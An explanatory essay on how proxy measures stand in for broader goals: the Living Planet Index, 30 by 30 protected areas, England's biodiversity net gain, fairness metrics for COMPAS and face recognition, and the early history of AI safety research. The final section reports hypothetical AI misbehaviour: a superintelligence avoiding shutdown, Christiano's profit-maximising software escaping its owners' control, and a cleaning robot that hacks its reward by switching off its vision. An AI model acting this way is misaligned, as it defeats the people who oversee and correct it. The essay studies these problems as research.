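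4. They combine the groups and regions into averages for land, fresh water and sea, giving more weight to those with more known species. The three averages then count equally.
5. They turn the final average back into an index that starts at 1 in 1970: *I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁ × 10^(average *d*ₜ).

Averaging logarithms produces a geometric mean, which multiplies ratios instead of adding them. Suppose one population falls from 100 animals to 1 and another rises from 100 to 199. There are still 200 animals, but the index becomes

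√(0.01 × 1.99) = √0.0199 ≈ 0.14

This is a fall of about 86 per cent. The method is reasonable because populations grow and shrink by multiplication, and a geometric mean lets a doubling in one population cancel out a halving in another. It also reflects the near disappearance of the first population in the example, which an ordinary average would hide. But the result is an average of proportional changes, and many people misread it as the share of animals lost.

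### Twenty per cent or fifty-eight

The weights in the fourth step greatly affect the result. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) calculated the change between 1970 and 2012 with and without the weights, using the same 14,152 populations.

| | Without species weights | With species weights |
|---|---|---|
| Land | +15% | −38% |
| Sea | +12% | −36% |
| Fresh water | −46% | −81% |
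| World | −20% | −58% |

The weighted world figure is the geometric mean of the three above it, since the cube root of 0.62 × 0.64 × 0.19 is about 0.42.

McRae and colleagues introduced the weights because biologists have studied some animals far more than others. The database covered 492 of the 725 bird species in the region that includes most of North America, but only 18 of the 2,480 reptile and amphibian species in the region that covers most of Africa. The weights bring the index closer to describing all vertebrates instead of mainly well-studied ones, but a few poorly studied populations then have to represent thousands of species.

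Critics have focused on this dependence on small numbers. In *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines* (2020), Brian Leung and colleagues found that fewer than 3 per cent of populations accounted for the whole average decline. Without those populations, the world trend became an increase. Removing only the worst results will improve any average, so this does not show that wildlife is recovering. Leung and colleagues concluded that conservationists should look for the clusters of extreme decline, which a world average conceals.

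Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, found that one declining population of vipers represented all land reptiles and amphibians in the region covering Europe and northern Asia from 1974 to 1977. The region's land index fell by 17 per cent, to 0.826, when the population's four records were included, but rose by 72 per cent, to 1.721, when they were left out. The effect on the index for all land animals was only about 3 per cent, and the index's managers no longer use that population in the global figure. However, other groups still depend on a single population in some years.

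Counting errors also push the index down. Suppose a population always has three animals. One pair of surveys counts three and then five, and another counts three and then one. The errors are the same size, but the index falls to √(5/3 × 1/3), or about 0.75. Longer series smooth out much of this error, but many series have only two counts. Toszogyova and colleagues found that leaving out the two-count series reduced the calculated decline by 14.3 per cent. They concluded that the index exaggerates the decline and that conservation needs better measures, but not that vertebrates are doing well.

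Other weaknesses in the data may make the index look too good. In the 2017 data, 63 per cent of the land sites were inside protected areas, where an even spread would have put 13 per cent. *Species life‐history strategies affect population responses to temperature and land‐cover changes* (Albaladejo‐Robles, Böhm and Newbold, 2022) notes that the database also has too many populations that conservationists are actively helping.

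The index's managers answered its critics in *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* (McRae, Cornford and colleagues, 2025). They accept that extreme trends can sway the index and that measurement error tends to lower it. They also cite an analysis that found no significant trend in the data after allowing for similarities between related species and nearby places. But they argue that an index of abundance gives earlier warning than a list of extinctions, because a species' numbers fall before it dies out. In their simulations, the index could also detect a strong recovery within about ten years, although the simulated data did not reflect how the quality of real records varies between regions.

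These arguments support using the index as a warning more than as a target. The current global framework lists it only as an optional indicator, partly because few countries have enough data for a national version. England has gone further and set a legal target to raise species abundance by 10 per cent in the longer term, measured by a similar index that includes insects and plants. Either a large recovery in a few species or a small recovery in many could meet that target.

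### Half up, half down

According to ZSL, the London zoological society that manages the Living Planet Index with WWF, the 2026 edition follows 35,803 populations of 5,790 species. It shows an average decline of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, notes that only 50 per cent of the populations fell, while 43 per cent rose and 7 per cent were stable, so headlines saying that the world has lost 73 per cent of its wildlife are wrong.

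The figures from different editions also can't be read as a trend. The figure rose from 69 per cent in 2022 to 73 in 2024, but most of that difference came from changes in the data, which altered the whole line as far back as 1970. The figure was 73 again in 2026, which doesn't mean that the decline has stopped.

WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) presents the index alongside measures of species' extinction risk, the share of original biodiversity that remains in a region, and recorded extinctions. All four point to decline. Together they are better evidence of a worldwide problem than any one alone, but their agreement doesn't make 73 per cent an accurate measure of the problem's size.

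### Seventeen per cent, then thirty

Governments can designate land for protection, but they cannot order animal populations to grow. In 2010, at Aichi in Japan, they agreed to protect 17 per cent of land and inland waters and 10 per cent of coastal and marine areas by 2020. They also agreed that the protected areas should include places of particular importance to biodiversity, be well managed, and form connected networks that represented different ecosystems. By the deadline, official coverage had reached almost 17 per cent of land and just under 8 per cent of the sea.

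The percentage target gave governments a reason to choose land that nobody else wanted. *High and Far* (Joppa and Pfaff, 2009) had already found that protected areas in most of 147 countries tended to be on higher, steeper ground, far from roads and cities. *Bias in protected-area location* (Venter et al., 2018) found that new protected areas between 2004 and 2014 still avoided good farmland and did not favour places with many threatened vertebrates. These areas added 85 threatened species to the network. Choosing land for its threatened species could have added 3,086 for the same area, or 2,553 for the same cost.

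The loss is an estimate, since governments cannot choose land freely, and a remote forest that is safe today may need protection later. Governments have taken some account of wildlife. According to Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Assessment* (2026), protected areas cover 19.6 per cent of land but 52 per cent of key biodiversity areas, sites scientists have identified as especially important for species or ecosystems.

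In December 2022, governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, with 23 targets for 2030. The third, known as 30 by 30, is to conserve at least 30 per cent of land and inland waters and 30 per cent of the sea. It also requires effective management and respect for the rights of Indigenous peoples. Dwyer (2026), in *COP17*, summarises a UN assessment that found national targets "less well-aligned" with these requirements than with the 30 per cent goal. Countries also did little to monitor or report on some of the requirements, including recognition of Indigenous territories.

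Estimates of how much land already counts differ. The official share in October 2026 was about 18.5 per cent. FIU News' *Nearly 27% of Earth's land is managed for conservation* (2026) describes a study in Nature that reached its higher figure by adding areas missing from the international records of 25 countries and territories. Cornwall's *We're way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew* (2026) reports that the additions range from sacred sites to reserves around water sources. Counting these places brings the world about eight percentage points closer to the target without changing how any of the land is managed, though some may have protected wildlife for centuries and they deserve recognition. The study also found that protection was unevenly spread across ecosystems, as in the official figures.

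Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026), from a group that campaigns for the target, contains much of the evidence against relying on area alone. Only 14 per cent of threatened species have enough protected habitat. Fewer than 7 per cent of protected and conserved areas have reported any assessment of how well their management works. In a study of more than 160,000 protected areas on land, 73 per cent lost some habitat between 2003 and 2019. Losses were lower in more strictly protected areas, so legal protection seems to help when governments enforce it.

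Existing commitments would bring coverage to about 27 per cent of land but only 12 per cent of the ocean by 2030, according to Together for the Ocean's *New analysis finds protecting 30% of the planet by 2030* (2026). The 30 per cent target is therefore achievable on land, where better record-keeping alone could close much of the remaining gap.

### Paying for a field in units

England's biodiversity net gain policy applies a number to individual building sites. The Environment Act 2021 requires most developers to leave habitats at least 10 per cent better than they found them, and to maintain the main improvements for 30 years. The rule took effect for large sites in February 2024 and small ones that April. A government formula defines "better":

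units = area in hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness runs from 0 for tarmac to 8 for the rarest habitats, and condition from 1 for poor to 3 for good. Strategic significance can add as much as 15 per cent in places identified in local plans as important for nature. For a new habitat, the formula also multiplies the score by factors below 1 if the habitat is difficult to create, takes years to mature or lies far from the development.

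Suppose a builder buys four hectares of ordinary grassland in moderate condition, in a place of no special significance. Half the site will become houses and roads, a quarter gardens and a quarter meadow. The meadow should take five years to reach moderate condition.

| | Hectares | Distinctiveness | Condition | Factor for delay | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: grassland | 4 | 2 | 2 | none | 16.0 |
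| After: houses and roads | 2 | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| After: gardens | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.965 | 1.9 |
| After: meadow | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.837 | 6.7 |

The builder needs 17.6 units and has 8.6, a shortfall of 9. A nearby farmer can supply the rest by turning cropland, worth 2 units a hectare, into the same kind of meadow, worth 6.7. Each hectare gains 4.7 units, so the builder has to pay for about 1.9 hectares. The builder then meets the target by replacing four hectares of ordinary grassland with 2.9 hectares of better meadow and one of gardens.

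The 10 per cent gain depends on the meadows reaching their promised condition. If both reach only poor condition, their scores halve and, with the other figures unchanged, the gain becomes a loss of about 51 per cent.

*Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain* (2021), by Sophus zu Ermgassen and colleagues, examined six councils that had adopted similar rules early. It found that developments reduced the area of non-urban habitat by 34 per cent, usually in return for smaller areas of better habitat that would appear years later. Developers planned to create 95 per cent of the units on or beside their own sites, where councils had little means of enforcing delivery. The study covered plans from before the national rule, so it can't show how the new habitats turned out. *Lost Nature* (2024), by researchers at the University of Sheffield, examined 42 new housing developments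 built under older planning conditions and found only about half of the wildlife features that builders had promised.

The proxy is also weaker for some kinds of wildlife than for others. Marshall and colleagues (2024) compared English sites' scores with surveys of what lived there. Sites with higher scores had more plant species, but not more birds or butterflies.

The formula does limit what developers can trade. They cannot replace a rare habitat with a larger area of a common one, and the ordinary calculation excludes ancient woodland and other irreplaceable habitats. These rules answer part of the objection to measuring different habitats on a single scale by forbidding some exchanges. The policy has also made builders pay for ordinary fields and scrub, which had often been treated as worthless in planning decisions.

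Small builders complained about the cost of surveys and units. In May 2025 the government consulted on easing the rules, and in December it announced an exemption for sites smaller than 0.2 hectares. It also proposed to consult on exempting housing on previously developed sites of up to 2.5 hectares. An exemption saves money where a survey costs more than the habitat is worth. But losses on exempt sites are no longer counted, and farmers who have created habitat to sell units lose some customers.

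### The case for a single number

In June 2020, while governments were negotiating the framework for 2030, Mark Rounsevell, Georgina Mace and colleagues argued in *A biodiversity target based on species extinctions* that conservation had too many targets. They proposed keeping extinctions of described species well below 20 a year for the next century. Scientists have described about two million species, and the natural extinction rate is roughly one per million species a year, or about two a year for all described species. The proposed limit was therefore about ten times the natural rate.

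Rounsevell and colleagues predicted that a clear number would win political and public support, as temperature limits such as 1.5°C had done for climate policy. Extinction is easy to understand and cannot be reversed. They also expected that preventing it would require governments to deal with its causes, including habitat loss and pollution, and that this would protect much else.

A few weeks earlier, Andy Purvis of London's Natural History Museum had rejected a single overriding target in *A single apex target for biodiversity would be bad news for both nature and people*. He predicted that money and attention would go to species at risk of extinction, many of which live in small areas, while ecosystems elsewhere continued to decline. People depend on abundant local wildlife to pollinate crops and keep soil and water healthy, and a country can lose most of that wildlife without losing a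 species. That October, Sandra Díaz and colleagues called for separate goals for ecosystems, species, genes and nature's benefits to people, because success on one would not make up for failure on another.

The two sides disagreed about whether an extinction target would also protect the rest of biodiversity. It would where governments saved species by protecting their habitats, but not where they kept species alive in zoos, seed banks and a few small reserves. Governments do both, but captive breeding is often the quickest way to prevent an imminent extinction, and a government close to its extinction limit would have good reason to use it. An extinction count also responds slowly, since biologists may need decades to be sure that a species has gone. Purvis therefore had the better argument about what a single target would protect. Rounsevell and colleagues had a good point about attention,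 since few people outside conservation could have named any of the twenty Aichi targets, and governments fully met none of them.

The 2022 framework followed the critics by setting four long-term goals as well as 23 targets. One of the goals includes a tenfold cut in the extinction rate by 2050. But the 30 by 30 target, with its own slogan and campaign groups, became the closest thing to a headline number. Public attention therefore settled on the area of land and sea protected, which is further from the original concern than the extinction rate is.

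Governments carried out the first review of the framework in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The UN assessment had found the world falling short on 22 of the 23 targets, with no progress on its key indicators for preventing extinctions. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that governments noted "with deep concern" that they would miss the 2030 targets unless they rapidly accelerated action. Rich countries had already failed to provide the $20 billion a year they had promised by 2025. Governments agreed on a list of priorities, the Yerevan Pathway, which includes cutting subsidies that harm nature, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Climate policy had a single target and the world is still set to exceed it, so this poor record doesn't show that a single target would have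 worked better for biodiversity.

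## How campaigns against algorithmic discrimination arrived at fairness metrics, 2016 to 2021

Governments and companies were using software to make decisions about people, and campaigners against algorithmic discrimination feared that this would deepen existing injustice. They soon had several numerical measures of fairness, but each was narrower than the original concern, and researchers proved that a decision system can rarely satisfy all of them at once.

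Campaigners worried about the use of algorithms in policing, credit and welfare. Police record more crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol most, so software trained on their records may send them back to the same places. A poor credit score makes borrowing more expensive, which can lead to missed payments and an even lower score. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks described how Indiana automated its welfare applications and turned down a million of them in three years, because the new system treated any mistake as a failure to cooperate. Racial discrimination was a large part of their concern, but campaigners also objected to the surveillance of poor people and to decisions that nobody could explain or reverse.

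American courts were meanwhile using risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. As attorney general, Eric Holder warned that the scores might "exacerbate unwarranted and unjust disparities" and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. In 2016 the commission said it was not studying them.

### ProPublica and COMPAS

In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published a study of COMPAS, a risk score sold by the company Northpointe. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then searched public records to see which of them the police had arrested for a new offence within two years. Broward officials used the score mainly to decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 or more as higher risk. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS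 Recidivism Algorithm* reports the main results.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not arrested again, share scored as higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share scored as low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored as higher risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied with the measure in the third row, which showed that black and white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at about the same rate. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) also defended COMPAS and concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics.

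ProPublica's data contained a mistake, though it didn't settle the dispute. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had included too many people who were rearrested, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting this barely changed the error rates in the first two rows.

### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that ProPublica's and Northpointe's measures are linked by an identity:

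FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Each term describes one group of defendants:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group whom police arrest again.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk whom police arrest again.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people arrested again whom the tool did not flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people not arrested again whom the tool did flag.

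The identity follows from counting people. The tool correctly flags a fraction *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. Dividing that by PPV gives the total fraction flagged, and subtracting the correct flags leaves the fraction flagged wrongly. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the fraction of the group not arrested again, gives the false-positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups have different base rates.

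| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms | 200 | 120 |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Flagged people in both groups are equally likely to be arrested again, and the tool misses the same share of people who are arrested again in each group. But among people who are not arrested again, the tool is more than twice as likely to flag those in the first group as those in the second.

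The tool's designers could bring the first group's false-positive rate down to 17 per cent while keeping the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 74 per cent of the people in that group whom police arrest again. Or they could keep the false-negative rate at 40 per cent and let the PPV in the first group rise to 0.78. A flag would then be stronger evidence against someone in the first group than against someone in the second. Chouldechova thought that letting the PPV differ might be best in some cases.

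In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because the PPV was similar for both groups despite this gap, some difference in error rates was unavoidable, but the identity doesn't show that the difference had to be as large as the one ProPublica found.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities, using three conditions. The probabilities should be accurate within each group, so that, for example, about 30 per cent of people given a 30 per cent risk reoffend. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups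 reoffend at the same rate. It can approximately meet them only if one of these is close to true. The result also applies to human judges who estimate risk.

Better statistics therefore could not settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. Someone had to judge whether it was worse for innocent people in one group to face more false alarms or for a score to mean different things for different groups. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

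The base rate is a proxy, because the data record arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often, the gap between the base rates partly reflects policing. Unequal policing had been one of the original worries, but in the identity it could appear only as part of *p*, which everyone took as given.

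The argument over error rates also drew attention away from the question of whether courts should use the scores at all. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that only 20 per cent of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime did so. A tool that predicts violence equally badly for both groups can still pass a test of equal treatment. Chouldechova nevertheless argued against abandoning risk scores, because much research finds statistical tools more accurate than professional judgement, and judges may be biased too.

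### Gender Shades

Face recognition soon gave campaigners a simpler case. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In two existing collections of test photographs, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist helped classify their skin types.

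Overall, the products got 88 to 94 per cent of the faces right, but their accuracy differed greatly between groups. The table gives each product's error rates in 2017. It also gives the gap in percentage points between the product's best and worst groups, both then and in August 2018, when researchers repeated the test.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Gap in 2017 | Gap in 2018 |
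|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 33.8 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 34.4 | 16.7 |

Microsoft, Face++ and IBM had all released new versions within seven months. Publicity seems to have helped, because two companies that the original study had not named did much worse in the 2018 test. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 per cent.

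Some of the reported progress depended on how companies counted errors. IBM announced an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, but it had included only the answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. The outside test found 17 per cent. IBM also built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr, without the consent of the people in them.

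Guessing gender was also a proxy for identifying suspects, the task that worried campaigners most. In 2019 the US standards agency, NIST, tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Companies could therefore fix the products Gender Shades tested without fixing the ones police used.

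### When accuracy is not the objection

Some campaigners did not want police to have accurate face recognition. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), Hassein, a programmer and organiser in Brooklyn, asked whose interests it would serve if machines could reliably identify Black people. Hassein pointed out that half of American adults were already in a police face-recognition database. Police in Baltimore had used the technology to identify people who took part in the unrest after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein proposed demanding a ban on police use instead of better training data.

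A lower error rate does not answer this objection and may strengthen it, because police can do more with a system that works. But Buolamwini and Gebru warned that a mistaken match could lead to a false accusation, and greater accuracy would protect some people from that even if it exposed others to more surveillance. Whether Black Americans would be better off overall depends on what police do with the matches, which a test of error rates does not measure.

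In *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (December 2018), Powles and Nissenbaum accepted that bias was real but called it "a captivating diversion" from the question of whether people should build these systems at all. A company could admit to bias, reduce it and present the result as progress while automated decisions continued to spread. In *No More Data Weapons*, the campaign group Data for Black Lives later urged people to stop building and funding such systems altogether.

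Later events only partly support the charge of diversion. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, restricted or banned government use of face recognition, and campaigners cited Gender Shades when they pressed Amazon to stop selling it to police. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use for a year and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. The protests were probably the immediate cause, but opponents could already show the error rates as evidence to shareholders and legislators, including people who did not share Hassein's view of the police.

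### What a model of fairness leaves out

By 2019 researchers had published many mathematical definitions of fairness and methods for making software satisfy them, mostly separately from research on AI safety. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argued that much of this work mistakenly treated fairness as a property of software, rather than of the court or workplace that the software is part of. Programmers are taught to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore what surrounds it.

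Their main example was a judge who uses a tool's scores. Suppose the tool flags 40 of every 100 black defendants and 40 of every 100 white defendants, and the judge detains everyone it flags except 4 of the black defendants and 12 of the white ones. The tool meets its standard of equal treatment because it flags both groups at the same rate, but the court detains 36 black defendants and 28 white ones. Designers who want to promise a fair result therefore have to study how judges use the scores.

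Selbst and colleagues also objected to reusing the same method in different settings. Programmers value reusable code, but a definition of fairness that suits hiring may be wrong for bail. An employer screening job applications may accept a few false positives because weak candidates can be rejected at interview, whereas a false positive in a criminal court may keep someone in jail.

A formula can also leave out part of what fairness means. Under American law, whether a decision is legal often depends on the reason for it, so an employer may break the law by dismissing a worker because of race but not by dismissing the same worker for another reason, although the outcome is identical. People also disagree about fairness and change their minds through politics and the courts, and writing one definition into software settles the question without that debate.

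The four-fifths rule in American employment law shows how people can reduce a legal process to a number. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats it as evidence of discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of another's. If an employer hires 30 per cent of male applicants, for example, hiring fewer than 24 per cent of female applicants would raise suspicion. That only starts the legal process. The employer may then show that its test is related to the job, and the applicant may show that a less discriminatory test would have worked as well. Computer scientists turned the 80 per cent figure into a formal definition of bias, and some employers came to treat it as the standard they had to meet.

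In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019), Abebe, Barocas and colleagues cite the rule as an example of Goodhart's law but defend measurement. Two of the co-authors, Kleinberg and Raghavan, had also helped prove the impossibility result. Abebe and her colleagues argue that fairness metrics are most useful for diagnosis. A researcher who shows that a product performs poorly for darker-skinned women has documented a harm without claiming that a more accurate product would end discrimination. Such diagnosis is especially valuable when a company keeps its methods secret.

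The history of COMPAS supports them. Courts had used risk scores for years, but in 2013 the psychologist Sarah Desmarais reviewed American research on 19 of them and found no substantial set of studies on racial bias. "The data do not exist," she told ProPublica. Before 2016, a defendant who suspected the score was biased had almost no evidence to show a judge.

Abebe and colleagues add that building a model forces officials to state choices that a vague standard can hide. For example, some pretrial tools combine the risk that a defendant will flee with the risk that they will miss a hearing for lack of transport. Once that definition is written down, a defence lawyer can challenge it. But they also warn that diagnosing a problem does not solve it, since the extent of homelessness and mass incarceration is well known and governments have ended neither.

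Fairness metrics suit harms that fall more heavily on one group than another, but are much less useful for a system that treats everyone badly. Indiana's welfare software would have passed a test of equal error rates if it had wrongly rejected the same share of black and white applicants, even though poor families would still have lost their benefits.

### Fairness measurement in 2025 and 2026

New York City wrote a fairness metric into law in 2021 and began enforcing the law in 2023. Employers that use automated hiring tools must publish a yearly independent audit comparing selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio between these rates, so employers must disclose the figures but have no formal target to meet. Federal policy moved the other way in April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate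 impact, the kind of discrimination that a gap in selection rates can reveal. Workers can still bring their own lawsuits under the Civil Rights Act.

The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on how people use a system. Since February 2025 it has banned software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, however accurate it is. It has also banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. For systems it permits but classes as high-risk, the Act requires developers to check their training data for bias but does not specify which of the competing definitions of fairness to use.

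## How AI safety moved from humanity's future to testable research problems, 2000 to 2021

AI safety started with concerns about machines that nobody had built, unlike the campaign against algorithmic discrimination, which started with systems that courts and employers were already using. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to bring about superhuman AI sooner, but within a few years it was working on how to prevent such AI from causing a disaster. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

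### Who controls the future

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether humanity would keep control of its future once machines became more intelligent than people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so it might not care about anything people value. Whatever its goal, it would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. In his best-known example, a machine that makes paperclips converts the whole planet into them. Yudkowsky stressed that such a machine could harm people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

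Much of this work was philosophy. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a machine should pursue the wishes humanity would have if it knew more and thought more clearly, since people's present wishes may be mistaken. Some of it was strategy, such as Bostrom's discussion of whether one project could gain a decisive lead over its rivals. MIRI also did mathematics, mainly on how an idealised reasoner should make decisions. Nobody could test much of this on the computers of the time. The concern was systemic, since it connected the design of machines to moral philosophy, competition between developers and international politics.

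### Working with the machines people had

By 2016 machine learning, in which programs learn from data or from trial and error, had produced systems that played video games and Go extremely well. That June six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed a different way to work on safety. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, limited the subject to accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers did not intend. They supported work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy but left those subjects to others. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

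- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** a robot that earns rewards when it sees no mess switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
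- **Distributional shift:** methods that are safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Bostrom's main question is almost absent from this list. Amodei and colleagues mention only briefly the problem of a machine that stops people from shutting it down, calling it "an interesting problem in its own right".

Paul Christiano, one of the six, kept more of the original worry. In November 2016 he argued for studying "prosaic" AI, meaning AI as capable as people and built by extending existing methods, without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10 per cent. His example was a business run entirely by software that has learned to maximise profit. Such a business might outcompete human firms, manipulate governments and eventually escape the control of its shareholders and the law. Prosaic alignment, the attempt to make such systems act on human wishes,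 therefore limited research to one kind of AI while still addressing the fear that people would lose control of it.

Some researchers at MIRI thought that nobody could make prosaic AI safe without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that strong evidence for this would be valuable, because it would show that safety depended on developers agreeing to hold back. MIRI had also begun to work on machine learning, but with a stricter standard. Taylor (2016) and three co-authors, including Yudkowsky, set out a research agenda covering eight areas and required solutions to work for systems far more capable than existing ones. They considered a method inadequate if it would fail once the system discovered some fact or strategy. An experiment on a current system cannot show directly that a method meets this standard.

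### From a worry to a box in a corner

Side effects are the clearest example of how researchers turned part of the early concern into a test. In Bostrom's paperclip story, a machine destroys things people value because its goal does not mention those things. Amodei and colleagues described a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room and has a vase in its path. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they could not list everything else the robot might damage. The reasoning is the same in both cases, but the stakes are much lower with the robot, because people can clean up a broken vase and switch the robot off.

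"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that avoiding side effects was "a proxy for the thing we really care about", which was avoiding harm to other people. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no reason to prevent it.

The next step was to define a side effect mathematically. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. They subtracted a penalty from the reward:

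total reward = task reward − *β* × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

Here *s* is the present state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* measures the difference between them, and *β* sets how much that difference matters. A suitable *β* lets an agent break eggs to make an omelette, which earns a large reward, but stops it from breaking a vase to save a few seconds.

Choosing the baseline proved difficult, as Krakovna and colleagues showed with small simulated worlds.

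| Baseline | Situation | What the penalty encourages |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | A conveyor belt is carrying sushi to a hungry customer | The agent takes the sushi off the belt so that nobody eats it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | A vase will fall off a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it | The agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt |
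| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Either of these | The agent leaves the sushi alone and keeps the vase safe |

The last baseline also requires forecasting delayed effects, because a vase the agent has just put on a conveyor belt won't break until later.

To measure the difference, they used the number of states that the agent can no longer reach:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

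The sum runs over every state *x* in the set *S*, and |*S*| is the number of states. In the simplest case, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it cannot. Suppose there are 100 states and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline. If it pushes a box to one side and can no longer reach 10 of them, *d* is 0.1. If it instead pushes the box into a corner and can no longer reach 60, *d* is 0.6.

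Suppose also that the safer route takes two more steps and each step takes one point off the agent's score. With *β* = 10, the penalty is 1 for the safer route and 6 for pushing the box into the corner, so the agent does better on the safer route. With *β* = 2, the penalties are 0.2 and 1.2, and the agent does better by pushing the box into the corner. Someone therefore has to decide how much caution is worth. The formula also gives every state the same weight, whatever it means to people. Losing the only copy of a family photograph is penalized no more than losing a blank sheet of paper if both put the same number of states out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues described avoiding the errors they had found as a bare minimum and did not claim to have solved the problem.

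The box comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of tests that several of the same researchers had published a year earlier. The tests take place in simulated worlds laid out as small grids. In the side-effects test, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step. The box blocks the shortest route. If the agent pushes the box down, the box gets stuck in a corner. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still be pushed back. The agent sees only this reward, while a hidden score also subtracts 5 points for leaving the box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner.

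Leike and colleagues trained two recent learning programs for a million steps each. Both learned to earn high rewards regardless of what happened to the box, as expected, since neither had a mechanism for dealing with side effects. The test gave researchers a precise way to compare later methods, but it worked only because its designers already knew which outcome they wanted to avoid and could score it as minus 10. Nobody could do that for humanity's future, which was a large part of the original problem.

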